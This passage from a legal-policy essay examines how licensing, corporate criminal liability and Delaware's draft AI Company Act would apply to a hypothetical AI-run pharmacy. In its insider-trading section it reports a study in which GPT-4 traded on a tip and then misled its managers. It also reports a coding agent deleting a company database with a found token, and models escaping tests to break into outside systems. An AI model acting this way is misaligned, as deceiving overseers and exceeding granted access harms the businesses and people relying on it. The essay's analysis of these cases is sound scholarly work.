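A sensible regime would rarely need full revocation. If the fault lay in one company's instructions, the regulator should stop only that company's agents. If it lay in the model, the regulator could bar the agents from handling one group of drugs, order a return to the previous version or bring back human approval, as Utah could by returning Doctronic to the first phase. The regulator would have to require pharmacies in advance to keep spare staff or a second model for such a change.

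### Limits on how much one person supervises

Many states already limit how many technicians a pharmacist may supervise, and legislators could set a similar limit for AI agents. Larkmoor could evade it by merging its agents into a few very busy ones, so a limit on prescriptions would work better. At 400 a day for each pharmacist, the company would need ten pharmacists, and each would have 72 seconds per prescription. That is still little time, and the choice of 400 would be arbitrary. A fixed limit would also count a vitamin refill the same as a new prescription for a blood thinner, and it would not rise if the company improved its system.

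North Carolina has a more flexible rule. It forbids pharmacists from dispensing at a rate that endangers the public, and forbids pharmacy owners from allowing it. A board could apply this rule to Larkmoor today, although the board and Larkmoor would argue about what rate is dangerous when software does most of the dispensing.

The nuclear industry shows how to answer that question with evidence. The reactor company NuScale wanted three licensed operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room, far fewer operators than the traditional rules would require. It tested crews on a simulator, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the plan in 2021. Larkmoor could run a similar test by planting errors in a normal day's prescriptions and adding pharmacists until they caught enough of the dangerous errors. The company should not choose the errors or the day. Crews also perform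 better in a test than during routine work years later, so the regulator would have to repeat the test without warning.

### Licensing the firm

Pharmacies need their own licences as well as licensed staff, and Missouri withdrew both the Hyatt engineers' personal licences and their company's authority to practise. Licensing the company makes sense when it is mostly AI-operated, because the company decides which model to buy, how many people to employ and whether to ship an order with a warning attached. A state could require Larkmoor, as a condition of its licence, to use tested models, keep complete logs and give a pharmacist the power to stop shipments.

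Utah's agreements are already close to licences for firms. Each covers one company and one product for a limited period, and the state can end it at any time and for any reason. A pharmacist has much stronger rights, because courts generally treat a pharmacist's licence as property that the state cannot take without a fair process. Weak rights for companies make it easier to stop a bad system quickly, but few companies would build a national pharmacy if the state could withdraw permission so easily.

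Firm licences are weakened by regulators' reluctance to close a large business and by the fact that fines fall on shareholders. If the firm's licence replaced the pharmacist's, nobody inside Larkmoor would have a professional reason of her own to refuse unsafe demands. It would be better to keep both licences and divide blame according to who had control. The law could let the pharmacist in charge file a notice with the state board that her workload is unsafe or that managers have overruled her. The company would then be responsible for the errors she had warned about, and she would be responsible only for her own. Some pharmacists would file a notice on their first day to protect themselves, so the board would have to inspect the pharmacy before accepting it. At Larkmoor, an inspector could check the pharmacist's claim about her workload using only the number of prescriptions and the length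 of her shift.

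## Criminal liability of companies and their officers

Only a criminal court can send a pharmacist to prison, and it usually requires proof of what she knew or intended. A company can also be prosecuted, and American courts then look for the guilty act and intention among the people who work for it. But at Larkmoor, often no human intends a particular act or even knows about it.

### How a company becomes guilty

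Early American courts thought a company could not commit a crime that required intent. The Supreme Court rejected that view in 1909, when it upheld the conviction of a railway whose freight managers had paid illegal rebates to a sugar refiner.

Under the modern federal rule, *respondeat superior* ("let the superior answer"), a company is guilty if one of its directors, officers, employees or agents commits a crime within the scope of their duties and intends, at least in part, to benefit the company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, part of its manual for prosecutors, shows how broadly courts read this test. A company can be guilty even if it had a policy against the conduct and made no money from it. In a 1985 case, a laboratory company argued that an employee of its subsidiary had broken the law only out of personal ambition.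 The appeals court upheld the conviction because the employee's promotion depended partly on the company's success.

A company is guilty only if the offender intended to benefit it, so it is not guilty of crimes against itself, such as a bookkeeper's theft. For many serious crimes, some states apply a stricter test than the federal courts and convict a company only if its board or a senior manager took part in the offence or recklessly tolerated it.

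### Adding up what employees know

In a large company, there may be no single employee who knows enough to be guilty. The First Circuit addressed this problem in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than that by handing one teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena.

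The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this "collective knowledge" instruction because large companies divide knowledge among many people and should not be able to plead ignorance as a result.

The crime also required a wilful failure to report. Jurors could find this if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duty. They could judge indifference by how the bank informed its staff of the law and checked that they followed it. There was evidence of both kinds of wilfulness. A former teller testified that a head teller had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". But the jury convicted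 only the bank, acquitting McDonough and both head tellers on trial.

A company can therefore be guilty of an offence even if none of its employees is. Later courts have been wary of extending the doctrine to combine several employees' innocent states of mind into one guilty intention. The doctrine also combines only what employees know. When one of Larkmoor's agents recorded that a batch of tablets seemed to be twice the labelled strength, no employee read the note, so there was no employee knowledge of the problem to combine.

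A court could count the agents' records as the company's knowledge, but Larkmoor would then be treated as knowing nearly everything. Its agents log 54 million actions a quarter, and a prosecutor with a good search tool could find an incriminating entry after almost any accident. A narrower rule would count only information that the company's systems could reasonably have brought to the attention of the person or agent that made the decision. It would cover the 400 repeated warnings about the dosing labels, which a simple program could have counted, but might not cover a single ambiguous note.

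### An insider trade that nobody ordered

Insider trading is a good test of these rules because it depends on what the trader knew. No federal statute defines it, and courts developed the offence from an SEC rule against securities fraud. Insiders break the rule if they trade their own company's shares using important non-public information. Since a 1997 Supreme Court decision, outsiders also break it if they trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. For a wilful violation, a person can be imprisoned for up to 20 years and a company can be fined up to $25 million.

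An AI system has committed something like insider trading in a laboratory. Manabat's *Artificial Insider* describes a 2024 study in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had OpenAI's GPT-4 manage a stock portfolio for a fictional firm. The researchers put the model under pressure with a manager's message that the company was doing badly, a failed search for safer trades, and a colleague's forecast of a falling market. An employee then told the model about a coming merger but warned that trading on the news was not allowed. When the model traded anyway, it had usually recognised in its reasoning that this was illegal, and it then misled its managers about why it had bought the shares.

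The researchers designed the study to provoke misconduct, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Manabat knew of no real case of insider trading by a misaligned AI system and found no statute or SEC rule written for such a case. But a real case could be hard to spot, whereas the researchers knew which trade to examine because they had planted the tip.

Suppose a drug wholesaler tells Larkmoor in confidence that another company is about to buy it, so that Larkmoor can prepare for changes in deliveries. The purchasing agents file the message. Another agent, which invests Larkmoor's spare cash, finds it and buys $2 million of the wholesaler's shares. When the takeover becomes public, the shares rise 30% and Larkmoor gains $600,000. No human read the message or approved the trade.

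If the finance chief had read the message and told the agent to buy, both she and Larkmoor would be guilty. The agent would have been her tool, like a telephone used to call a broker.

The case is harder if she read the message but knew nothing of the trade. Larkmoor knew about the takeover through her and bought the shares, but she did not trade. Under an SEC rule, a company has a defence if it shows that "the individual making the investment decision" was unaware of the information and that it had reasonable policies to prevent insider trading. At Larkmoor, no individual made the decision. A court would have to decide whether the company loses the defence for that reason or whether the rule doesn't fit the case.

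If nobody read the message, no human had knowledge or an intention to deceive that the prosecutor could attribute to Larkmoor. The prosecutor's best remaining argument is that the company was flagrantly indifferent because it let a trading agent read confidential messages. That could amount to recklessness, which most courts accept as sufficient in a civil case by the SEC, but it may not be enough to prove a wilful crime.

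Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, describes this gap in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019). Blaming a programmer seldom closes it, because many serious corporate offences require purpose or knowledge, and a programmer may only have been careless. A system that learns for itself can also cause harm even if everyone involved was innocent. Diamantis argues that the law therefore gives companies an incentive to automate too early, since misconduct by software carries less legal risk for them than the same misconduct by employees. This incentive is probably small compared with the savings in wages.

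### Whether an AI agent is an "agent" in law

The federal test covers crimes by a company's "agents" as well as its employees, so prosecutors could close the gap if an AI agent counted as a legal agent. It almost certainly does not, because a legal agent has to be a person. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many judges, wrote in 2006 that computer programs are instruments of the people who use them and cannot be agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which focuses on Australia, finds that no AI system is yet a legal person and that the law traces the actions of AI systems back to legal persons.

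If the law treats software as an instrument, Larkmoor is the buyer of any shares its agent buys. But many crimes require knowledge or intent, and an instrument has neither, so this treatment cannot establish that Larkmoor had them. Courts could stretch the word "agent" to cover software, but they usually resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so legislators will probably have to change the law. Delaware's draft bill for AI-managed companies would presume that the company had the knowledge and intent its AI agent appeared to have.

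### Attributing an algorithm's conduct to the company

Diamantis has proposed several ways to hold companies responsible without treating software as a person. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis 2021) treats an algorithm's act as the company's only if the company both controls the algorithm and shares in its benefits, because either condition alone would make too many companies responsible. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022) turns this into a test of employment. A company that substantially controls an algorithm and substantially benefits from it should be liable for its harms as if the algorithm were a human employee.

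Larkmoor easily passes this test for its trading agent, since it writes the instructions, can switch the agent off and keeps the profits. The developer is a harder case because it controls the model's behavior far more deeply than Larkmoor does and earns a fee for every task. If both companies "employ" the agent, each will blame the other, and a court will have to decide whether the fault came from the training or the instructions.

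The employment test does not settle what the algorithm "knew". In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis (2019) takes a philosophical theory that a person's mind can include outside aids, such as a calculator, and applies it to companies and their algorithms. He writes on the Oxford Law Blogs that a company that uses an algorithm in an employee's role should have the same mental state as a company whose employees behaved the same way. If a human trader who had never bought shares in a wholesaler opened the wholesaler's message and bought its shares an hour later, jurors would infer that he knew what he was doing. They could draw the same inference about Larkmoor from its agent's log.

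This comparison is the most useful part of the proposal because it relies on a kind of inference jurors already make. But software can behave in ways no human would, and a company might be convicted of a crime because of a strange malfunction that only looked deliberate. A trading agent may also read 10,000 documents before buying shares, so the presence of a confidential document among them is much weaker evidence of why it bought than it would be for a person who had read three. Prosecutors could rerun the agent's decision without the confidential document to see whether it still bought the shares, which they can't do with a human trader.

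In *Catching the Corporate Conscience*, Bant would look at the company instead of the software. Her model of "systems intentionality" treats a company's systems, policies and practices as evidence of its state of mind. If Larkmoor had rewarded its trading agent only for returns, given it every confidential message and ignored an earlier suspicious trade, a court could conclude that the company accepted insider trading as part of how it worked. This approach seems fairer than guessing at an agent's thoughts, and it would apply equally to a firm staffed by people. The approach is less convincing where a company never thought about the risk, which looks like carelessness rather than intent.

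No liability model yet does everything a court would need. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) sets out criteria that include good outcomes for victims and a realistic chance of adoption, and concludes that most available models fail them.

### Officers punished for their position

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an officer can be guilty of a violation because she had the position and power to prevent or correct it and did not. Prosecutors do not have to prove that she or anyone else knew about the violation.

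The Supreme Court established the responsible corporate officer doctrine in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. Some shipments were mislabelled or did not meet the required standard. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree on the company's guilt. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, reasoning that Congress had put the burden on people who could protect the public from dangerous products because customers could not protect themselves.

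*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the doctrine to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in an Acme warehouse in Baltimore, and the FDA wrote to Park about it. He consulted his staff and concluded that they were handling the problem, but a second inspection found that rats were still getting at the food. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and fines totalling $250. It also recognised a defence for an officer who was powerless to prevent or correct the violation.

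In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for Austin DeCoster and his son Peter, who ran an egg company. Its eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, with nearly 2,000 reported illnesses. Both men had pleaded guilty to misdemeanours, and prosecutors acknowledged having no evidence that either had known the eggs were contaminated. But the company's own tests had found salmonella in its henhouses increasingly often, and the trial judge had found that the DeCosters did too little about it.

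This doctrine works better than the ordinary rules when a company automates, because it applies even if nobody told the officer what was happening. Even if Larkmoor replaces its clerks with software, it still has a chief executive who decides which agents to use and can stop them. In some ways he has more power over them than Park had over 36,000 people, since he can change all 3,000 agents' instructions in an afternoon. When Larkmoor's labels told patients to take a weekly drug every day, its medicines were probably misbranded under the same food and drug law. The directors would probably owe the company nothing for failing to notice the warnings, but the chief executive could face up to a year in prison.

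However, the doctrine applies mainly to food, drugs and some environmental offences, and not to insider trading or most fraud. Larkmoor's chief executive could therefore go to prison for a label he never saw, but not for a share purchase made without his knowledge. Legislators accepted liability without knowledge to protect public safety, and few people would want to extend it to every business crime.

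Automation also strengthens the main objection to the doctrine, that it punishes people who have done nothing wrong. In *Dotterweich*, Justice Frank Murphy dissented on the ground that "guilt is personal". An officer who cannot follow what 3,000 agents do may have even less chance to prevent a particular violation than Park had. A conviction may also have consequences worse than the formal penalty. In 2007, three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty as responsible officers to misbranding. The health department then barred them from federal health programmes for 12 years. An appeals court later agreed that the department could exclude them but ordered it to explain the length of the ban.

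One judge in the *DeCoster* majority reasonably answered that the doctrine punishes officers only for their own negligence. On that view, the chief executive would be guilty because he ran a pharmacy with no way of noticing 400 identical warnings, not because a label was wrong. He would have a good defence if he had installed and tested a sensible alarm that failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. Writing this into the law would make prison sentences easier to justify and clarify what officers need to build. It would also prevent a company from using a figurehead to protect its real decision-makers, provided courts looked for the person who had the power to fix the problem.

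### What a fine can deter

The U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors that charging individuals may be the strongest deterrent to corporate crime. A simple calculation shows why.

Suppose an illegal practice earns a company $10 million, the authorities have a 20% chance of detecting it, and the fine is $30 million, including any profit the company has to give up. The expected fine is 0.2 × $30 million, or $6 million, so the practice is profitable on average. To deter the company with fines alone, the fine would have to exceed $50 million or the chance of detection would have to exceed one in three.

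Now suppose the practice also needs a manager who would accept her risk of prison only for $5 million. The total expected cost rises to $11 million and the practice no longer pays. If the company has only $5 million and has already paid its profits to its owners, however, the expected fine falls to $1 million:

| Situation | Expected cost | Average gain from the practice |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million fine, nobody risks prison | $6 million | $4 million |
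| $30 million fine, a manager risks prison | $11 million | −$1 million |
| Company has only $5 million, nobody risks prison | $1 million | $9 million |
| Company has only $5 million, a manager risks prison | $6 million | $4 million |

Raising the fine beyond what the company can pay does nothing. Even if the authorities were certain to detect the practice, the thinly funded company would lose $5 million and its owners would still be $5 million ahead. On legal personhood for machines, *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) similarly argues that ordering a machine to pay damages is "an empty formality" if it owns nothing. Courts can sometimes recover money that owners took out to avoid a debt. A regulator could also require the company to post a bond before it starts trading, which would work better than insurance because insurers generally cannot cover criminal fines.

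The table probably understates the manager's importance, because it treats her money and the company's as one sum. If her bonus were 5% of the profit, she would gain only $500,000 from a practice that made $10 million, and only a practice that made $100 million would tempt her. The company could pay her more to take part, but an unexplained $5 million bonus would give prosecutors excellent evidence.

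Companies managed by software would have no such person. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports a study in which Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre make the same comparison. A company with nobody to imprison can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, whereas a competitor run by people must also consider prison. Larkmoor has officers, but for crimes that require knowledge, the threat of prison means little to officers who know nothing. It is therefore closer to the first row of the table than the second.

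Real companies do not decide everything by weighing profits against fines. A pharmacy convicted of fraud can lose the right to bill Medicare, which might hurt it more than any fine. An AI agent weighs profits against penalties only if its training or instructions lead it to.

### Blaming the machine

Lawmakers and regulators have begun to reject the excuse that an AI system acted by itself. Markovic explains that California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. If Larkmoor's poisoned patients sued in California, the company could not use that defense, but it could still dispute what caused the injuries or argue that the developer shared the fault.

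AB 316 applies to civil claims and removes only a defence. It does not help a prosecutor who has to prove that somebody knew about the wholesaler's takeover.

The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, took a similar position at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports that he called AI agents tools, criticised human-sounding language about them as an attempt to shield companies from liability, and said that "audit trails tell the real story". *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Ferguson believed these trails had shown supposedly uncontrolled systems following people's instructions.

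AI agents don't always follow their instructions. Brinsa describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small software company, where a coding agent with explicit safety rules ran into a problem with its login details, found a password-like token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database in about nine seconds. The agent disobeyed its instructions but used only access that the company's systems had left open. Ferguson's approach still works here if the question is who gave the software so much power. His remarks are not law, but the FTC can act on them in many cases without proving intent, because a business practice can be unfair or deceptive even if nobody meant it to be.

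Criminal law is less flexible. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems without a human telling them to. The FTC has opened an investigation into both companies and the evaluator METR. But the main federal hacking statute punishes a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that such laws are poorly equipped to deal with autonomous agents. If an agent is only a tool and no person intended the break-in, the agent's owner may not have committed that crime, even if the break-in caused a great deal of damage.

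Prosecutors also influence companies through their decisions about whom to charge. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) helps them judge whether a company made a serious effort to prevent crime. The September 2024 update added questions about how the company manages the risks of AI, whether it monitors its AI systems, what standard of human decision-making it compares them with, and how quickly it can detect and correct bad decisions. A company with good answers may avoid charges or pay a smaller fine.

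These are the right questions for a firm like Larkmoor, which would answer the last one badly because it shipped wrongly labelled medicine for six weeks after its own agents had found the mistake. But a company gains less from good answers if prosecutors could not convict it anyway. Food and drug law does not require proof of knowledge for the mislabelled medicine, so the guidance gives Larkmoor a strong reason to improve its monitoring. For the insider trade, however, the company might be safer from conviction if no human ever looked at what its trading agent was reading.

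## Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company Act

Courts have no settled way to decide what a company knows when only its software has read the relevant message. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would set a rule by statute for a new type of company. The bill would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent manages and a single member owns, and a temporary state programme to test such companies.

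Delaware had been working on the idea for about a year. A 2025 resolution assigned the drafting to the state's AI Commission, Delaware News reported. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) later wrote that Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez had formed a group to work out a structure, and that one of the commission's subcommittees would turn it into a bill. The principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington.

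### An AI agent as manager

An AIC's manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that pursues set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The member designates the agent, which then runs the business. If the AIC loses its manager, the member must run the business and designate another AI agent within 30 days. A court can dissolve an AIC that has had no AI agent for 30 days, even if people have been managing it during that time.

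The draft defines "person" to include an AI agent wherever the word refers to the manager, which avoids a dispute about whether software can serve as manager. It also makes the manager a legal agent of the AIC, which software almost certainly cannot be under current law.

The draft assumes a single manager, but Larkmoor has 3,000 agents running on one model, and it may be hard to tell which one is the manager. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a similar entity called an "A-corp", argues that the law needs to tie each agent's actions to a human and to tell one agent from another. A company helps with both, because it has a named owner and stays the same when its software changes. A supplier with an unpaid bill could sue the AIC without finding out which agent placed the order. Unlike an A-corp, which humans own, an AIC can have another company as its member.

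The AIC's operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training. The member can retrain the agent without amending the agreement as long as the summary stays correct, which gives the member a reason to keep it vague. The agreement is private, and the public certificate that forms the AIC may not include such details.

The manager must document every action in a signed record, which at Larkmoor's pace would mean 54 million records a quarter. The draft does not require anyone to read these records, or require a format that would reveal later changes. A company in the test programme must keep its records, including everything the agent receives or produces, for at least two years after leaving the programme. But people with claims against a dissolved AIC can have up to three years to sue, so the company could lawfully delete the evidence a year before the last claims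 arrive.

### Presumed knowledge and intent

Under the draft, a court would presume that an AI agent and its AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or "can derive from the structure, abilities, and training of the AI Agent". Unlike the court in *Meridian*, it would not have to find a person who knew the fact. It would presume, for example, that an AIC in Larkmoor's position knew about the double-strength tablets and the 400 mismatched labels.

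The words "can derive" cover much more. A model trained on medical textbooks could probably work out dangerous interactions between thousands of drugs, and the AIC would be presumed to know about all of them, even if no agent had considered them. Defendants can usually rebut a presumption, but the draft does not specify how. An AIC might rerun its agent's decision 100 times to show that the agent rarely made the connection. A better rule would cover only facts the agent had recorded or could reasonably have been expected to look for.

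The draft also presumes that an agent intended its acts and any consequences that "an ordinarily prudent individual" could reasonably foresee. A prudent person would foresee that a label telling patients to take a weekly drug every day could lead to poisoning. The law would therefore presume that an agent that shipped such labels intended the poisoning, even if it had only followed a badly written instruction. The presumption could help patients prove their case but make it harder for them to collect damages, because liability insurance commonly excludes harm that the insured intended.

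Prosecutors could not safely rely on this presumption. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge could not tell jurors to presume that a defendant intended the ordinary consequences of his acts, because the prosecution has to prove intent. The same objection would probably apply to a company on trial. A state also cannot change what a federal crime requires, so the draft would not settle whether Larkmoor committed insider trading when its agent bought the wholesaler's shares. Even in state civil cases, lawyers could dispute whether the presumptions apply to every claim against an AIC or only to questions under the Act.

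The presumptions cover the agent and the AIC but not the member, so an owner who never looks at the records is not presumed to know what is in them.

### The member's duties

The member can be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or limited liability company. A member that is not an individual acts through a "member representative", who must be human. The AIC must give the representative's name to its registered agent, the firm that accepts legal papers for it. The representative accepts the authority of Delaware's courts but takes on no separate duty to supervise the AI agent. An AIC cannot own another AIC, but a limited liability company with no other business could own one.

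The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but these would be hard to enforce because only the member can sue in the AIC's name. A member that neglected the AIC would have to sue itself, since there are no other owners to bring a derivative suit. If the AIC went bankrupt, a bankruptcy trustee might be able to bring the claim. The duties would still have one practical effect, since the AIC must reimburse the member for most liabilities it incurs as member, but not for those that arise from a breach.

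The member must also sign most of the AIC's official filings, under penalty of perjury. This resembles the certification that Larkmoor's finance chief signs but covers much less. The filings contain facts such as the AIC's name, address and purpose, not its accounts or an assessment of its controls. The member may instead have an agent sign, and the draft does not clearly require that agent to be human. If the AI manager signed a false filing, nobody could imprison it for perjury. Anyone misled by the filing could recover damages only from someone who had known it was false.

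The draft's clearest requirement for human presence is that the registered agent's office in Delaware must have an officer, director or managing agent who is generally there during business hours. Someone suing an AIC could therefore count on finding a person to take the papers, though that person might know nothing about the business.

### The liability shield and its exceptions

A limited liability company's debts belong to the company, which protects its owners. The draft gives an AIC's member the same basic protection. The member is also not liable merely because the AIC acted as the member's tool or legal agent, provided the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when it did the harmful act.

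To meet that standard, the AIC must be able to stay in business, have enough capital for the kind of business it does, and pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State. It must also hold at least that minimum in cash or cash equivalents.

Even a well-funded AIC does not protect a member from liability if the member used it for fraud or a "willful violation of law", which the draft defines broadly to include violations that the violator should have known were of a prohibited kind. The member is also liable if it caused or allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The member is generally not liable if the AI agent breaks the law by itself while pursuing that purpose. The hardest cases would fall in between. For example, a member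 might tell an agent to raise refill revenue by 20% and let the agent choose how. If the agent then submitted false claims, a court would have to decide whether the member had "used" the AIC to submit them.

Suppose the minimum is $1 million, and an AIC has $2 million in debts and $4 million in assets, including $1.5 million in cash. It passes both numerical tests. Its agent then sends out wrongly labelled medicine, and the AIC owes the victims $30 million. If the member is protected, the creditors share $4 million against debts of $32 million, or 12.5 cents for each dollar owed.

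But the draft also requires the member to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and lets creditors enforce this duty. Taken literally, the member would have to contribute more than $29 million to bring the AIC's assets above its debts plus the minimum, and the protection would be almost worthless. Yet the draft also protects the member from the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court might resolve the conflict by limiting the duty to the capital the business needed before the accident. Lawmakers should choose one reading themselves, because critics cannot judge whether the protection is too generous until they know which reading applies.

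Timing could also cause disputes. The shipping error would create possible liabilities starting with the first wrong label, and by the sixth week these might exceed the AIC's assets. The member could then be protected against the first patients' claims but not the last patients', even if nobody had noticed the error in between.

### The test programme

An applicant would need approval to form an AIC from a committee with ten voting members. These would be the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the AI Commission, four people appointed by the governor (two Delaware lawyers and two people with AI experience) and two people chosen by the Secretary of State. Four legislators would attend without a vote. The Secretary of State would also chair the committee, run the programme day to day and set the minimum capital.

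An applicant must list its past convictions, describe the risks to the public, show that it has enough capital and present a plan for ending the test. It must also describe its emergency measures and swear that it can shut the AI agent down, but the draft does not require it to demonstrate a shutdown. The Secretary of State has 10 business days to review an application, and the committee normally has 30 calendar days from filing to decide, which is a short time to assess an AI system that will run a company alone.

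The committee can exempt an applicant from state laws, regulations and licensing requirements, but not from criminal or consumer protection law, and the applicant can still be sued for damages. The state agency that enforces a rule must agree before the committee can waive it. This improves on Utah's prescription pilot, in which the medical licensing board had no such veto.

Before dealing with a customer, the AIC must disclose who owns it, the liability protections that apply, and when the test will end. It must also make clear that the state does not endorse it and explain how to complain. A customer that goes ahead agrees to take disputes to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which decides cases without a jury. The AIC does not have to disclose which AI model manages it or how often the model has made serious mistakes.

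The public would learn little more, because records that companies give to the programme are exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, though officials may share them with other regulators, auditors and grand juries. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, had promised in remarks reported by Government Technology that regulators "and the public" would be involved from the start. Protecting trade secrets and security weaknesses justifies withholding some records but not every accident report, and Utah has published useful figures about its own pilot.

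Courts would also have little role in reviewing decisions. Applicants cannot appeal the committee's decisions, and its rules are exempt from the usual procedures for public comment and judicial review. The Secretary of State can immediately suspend a company that she has reasonable grounds to believe is breaking the law or harming the state's interests, and can order its AIC to dissolve. The company can appeal only to the committee she chairs. A court could review her decision after the agent had stopped, which would still let her act quickly when an agent is doing damage.

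Each test may last 24 months. The programme would start no later than six months after the bill became law and run for 30 months. The Act would expire 36 months after it became law unless legislators extended it. The committee's final report is due within six months of the last test's end, so it could arrive after the Act had expired. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether to extend the Act without the report meant to inform them, a problem that an earlier deadline would fix.

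### Checkpoints the draft leaves out

The draft places no fiduciary duty on the AI manager. The manager must follow the Act and the operating agreement, and a court might find further duties in the general law of agency, which normally requires agents to be loyal. The draft provides no penalty for breaching these duties.

The draft also has no provisions on internal audit, officers certifying accounts or whistleblowers. An AIC needs no officers. If its agent cheats customers, the records may show it, but the draft does not put anyone in charge of looking for cheating or protect a contractor who reports it. The member's duty of care might require some monitoring, but customers and contractors could not enforce that duty.

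Supporters can fairly reply that a single owner needs these protections less than thousands of shareholders do, because the owner can inspect every record, replace the agent and close the business. That addresses the concern about investors but not the one about customers, who cannot see the records. The committee could fill some of the gaps by attaching conditions to its approvals or requiring regular reports. For example, it could require someone independent of the member to test whether the agent's warnings reach a human.

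### Larkmoor as an AIC

Suppose Larkmoor keeps its listed company and applies to run its dispensing through a subsidiary, Larkmoor Supply AIC. The subsidiary could not sell to Larkmoor's usual customers, because the draft allows tests only with "entities", which it defines to exclude individuals. For the same reason, only an entity can apply to own an AIC during the programme, although the general rules would allow a human owner. Larkmoor Supply could sell to nursing homes and clinics, but their managers would receive the disclosures, and the patients who took the medicine might never hear that an AI agent ran the pharmacy.

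Larkmoor Supply would want an exemption from the requirement for a pharmacist in charge, but Delaware's pharmacy regulator could refuse it. A Delaware law that took effect in April 2026 already prevents an AI agent from being licensed as a nurse, physician or physician assistant, according to Morrison Foerster. Pharmacists are not on that list. Even if Delaware granted the exemption, other states could still require a licensed pharmacist before Larkmoor shipped medicine to them.

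Federal law would apply in full. Larkmoor Supply could dispense prescription drugs only on a licensed practitioner's order, and could not bill Medicare for refills that nobody had requested. If it shipped the wrong dosing labels, prosecutors could charge whoever had the power to prevent the error. They would probably choose an officer of Larkmoor's parent company, who would argue that Delaware law had put the AI agent in charge. Prosecutors could answer that the parent chose the agent and could have shut it down at any time. The parent's chief executive and chief financial officer would still have to certify accounts that included Larkmoor.

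The 400 warnings would be much stronger evidence against Larkmoor Supply than against the original company, because the draft would presume that Larkmoor knew about them. But nothing in the draft would have made the warnings more likely to reach the pharmacist. The presumption applies after an injury, so it helps prevent one only if the parent expects to pay. If the shield limited the victims' recovery to the subsidiary's assets, Larkmoor would have less reason to install an alarm than it has now.

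Shutting the subsidiary down would create another risk, because the nursing homes would still need medicine the day after the state suspended it. The application must explain how Larkmoor would transfer its obligations, but that plan is useful only if another pharmacy has agreed to take the orders.

### The case for the bill and the objections

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that AI agents will do business whether or not states approve. John Nay founded Norm Ai, a company that encodes laws and regulations into AI systems. He and the Secretary of State think a ban would fail and that, without a legal home in the United States, autonomous businesses would move offshore or onto anonymous networks. An AIC would give people who deal with an AI agent a company to sue, with capital and a record of its actions. According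 to Spotlight Delaware, Callahan said at a June meeting that an investment bank was already giving agents access to its trading platforms, and that no clear party was accountable when such agents caused harm.

That last claim is too strong. If a bank's agent makes a bad trade, the bank is responsible for it, just as Air Canada was responsible for its chatbot. The argument works better for software with no identifiable owner. But an owner who wants to stay anonymous is unlikely to apply to a programme where applicants disclose names, capital and past convictions, so the AIC would mostly attract companies that people can already sue.

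Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield was the incentive to take part, and compared it to that of an ordinary limited liability company. But a business could form an ordinary limited liability company, let AI agents do the work, and avoid the AIC's minimum capital and record-keeping requirements. Exemptions from state rules might be a reason to choose an AIC, though Callahan and another member of the state's AI committee could not predict which exemptions companies would request. Asked whether an AIC might run a small nuclear plant, Zeberkiewicz said the question was fair but doubted that a company would try it. Federal nuclear rules would also be an obstacle.

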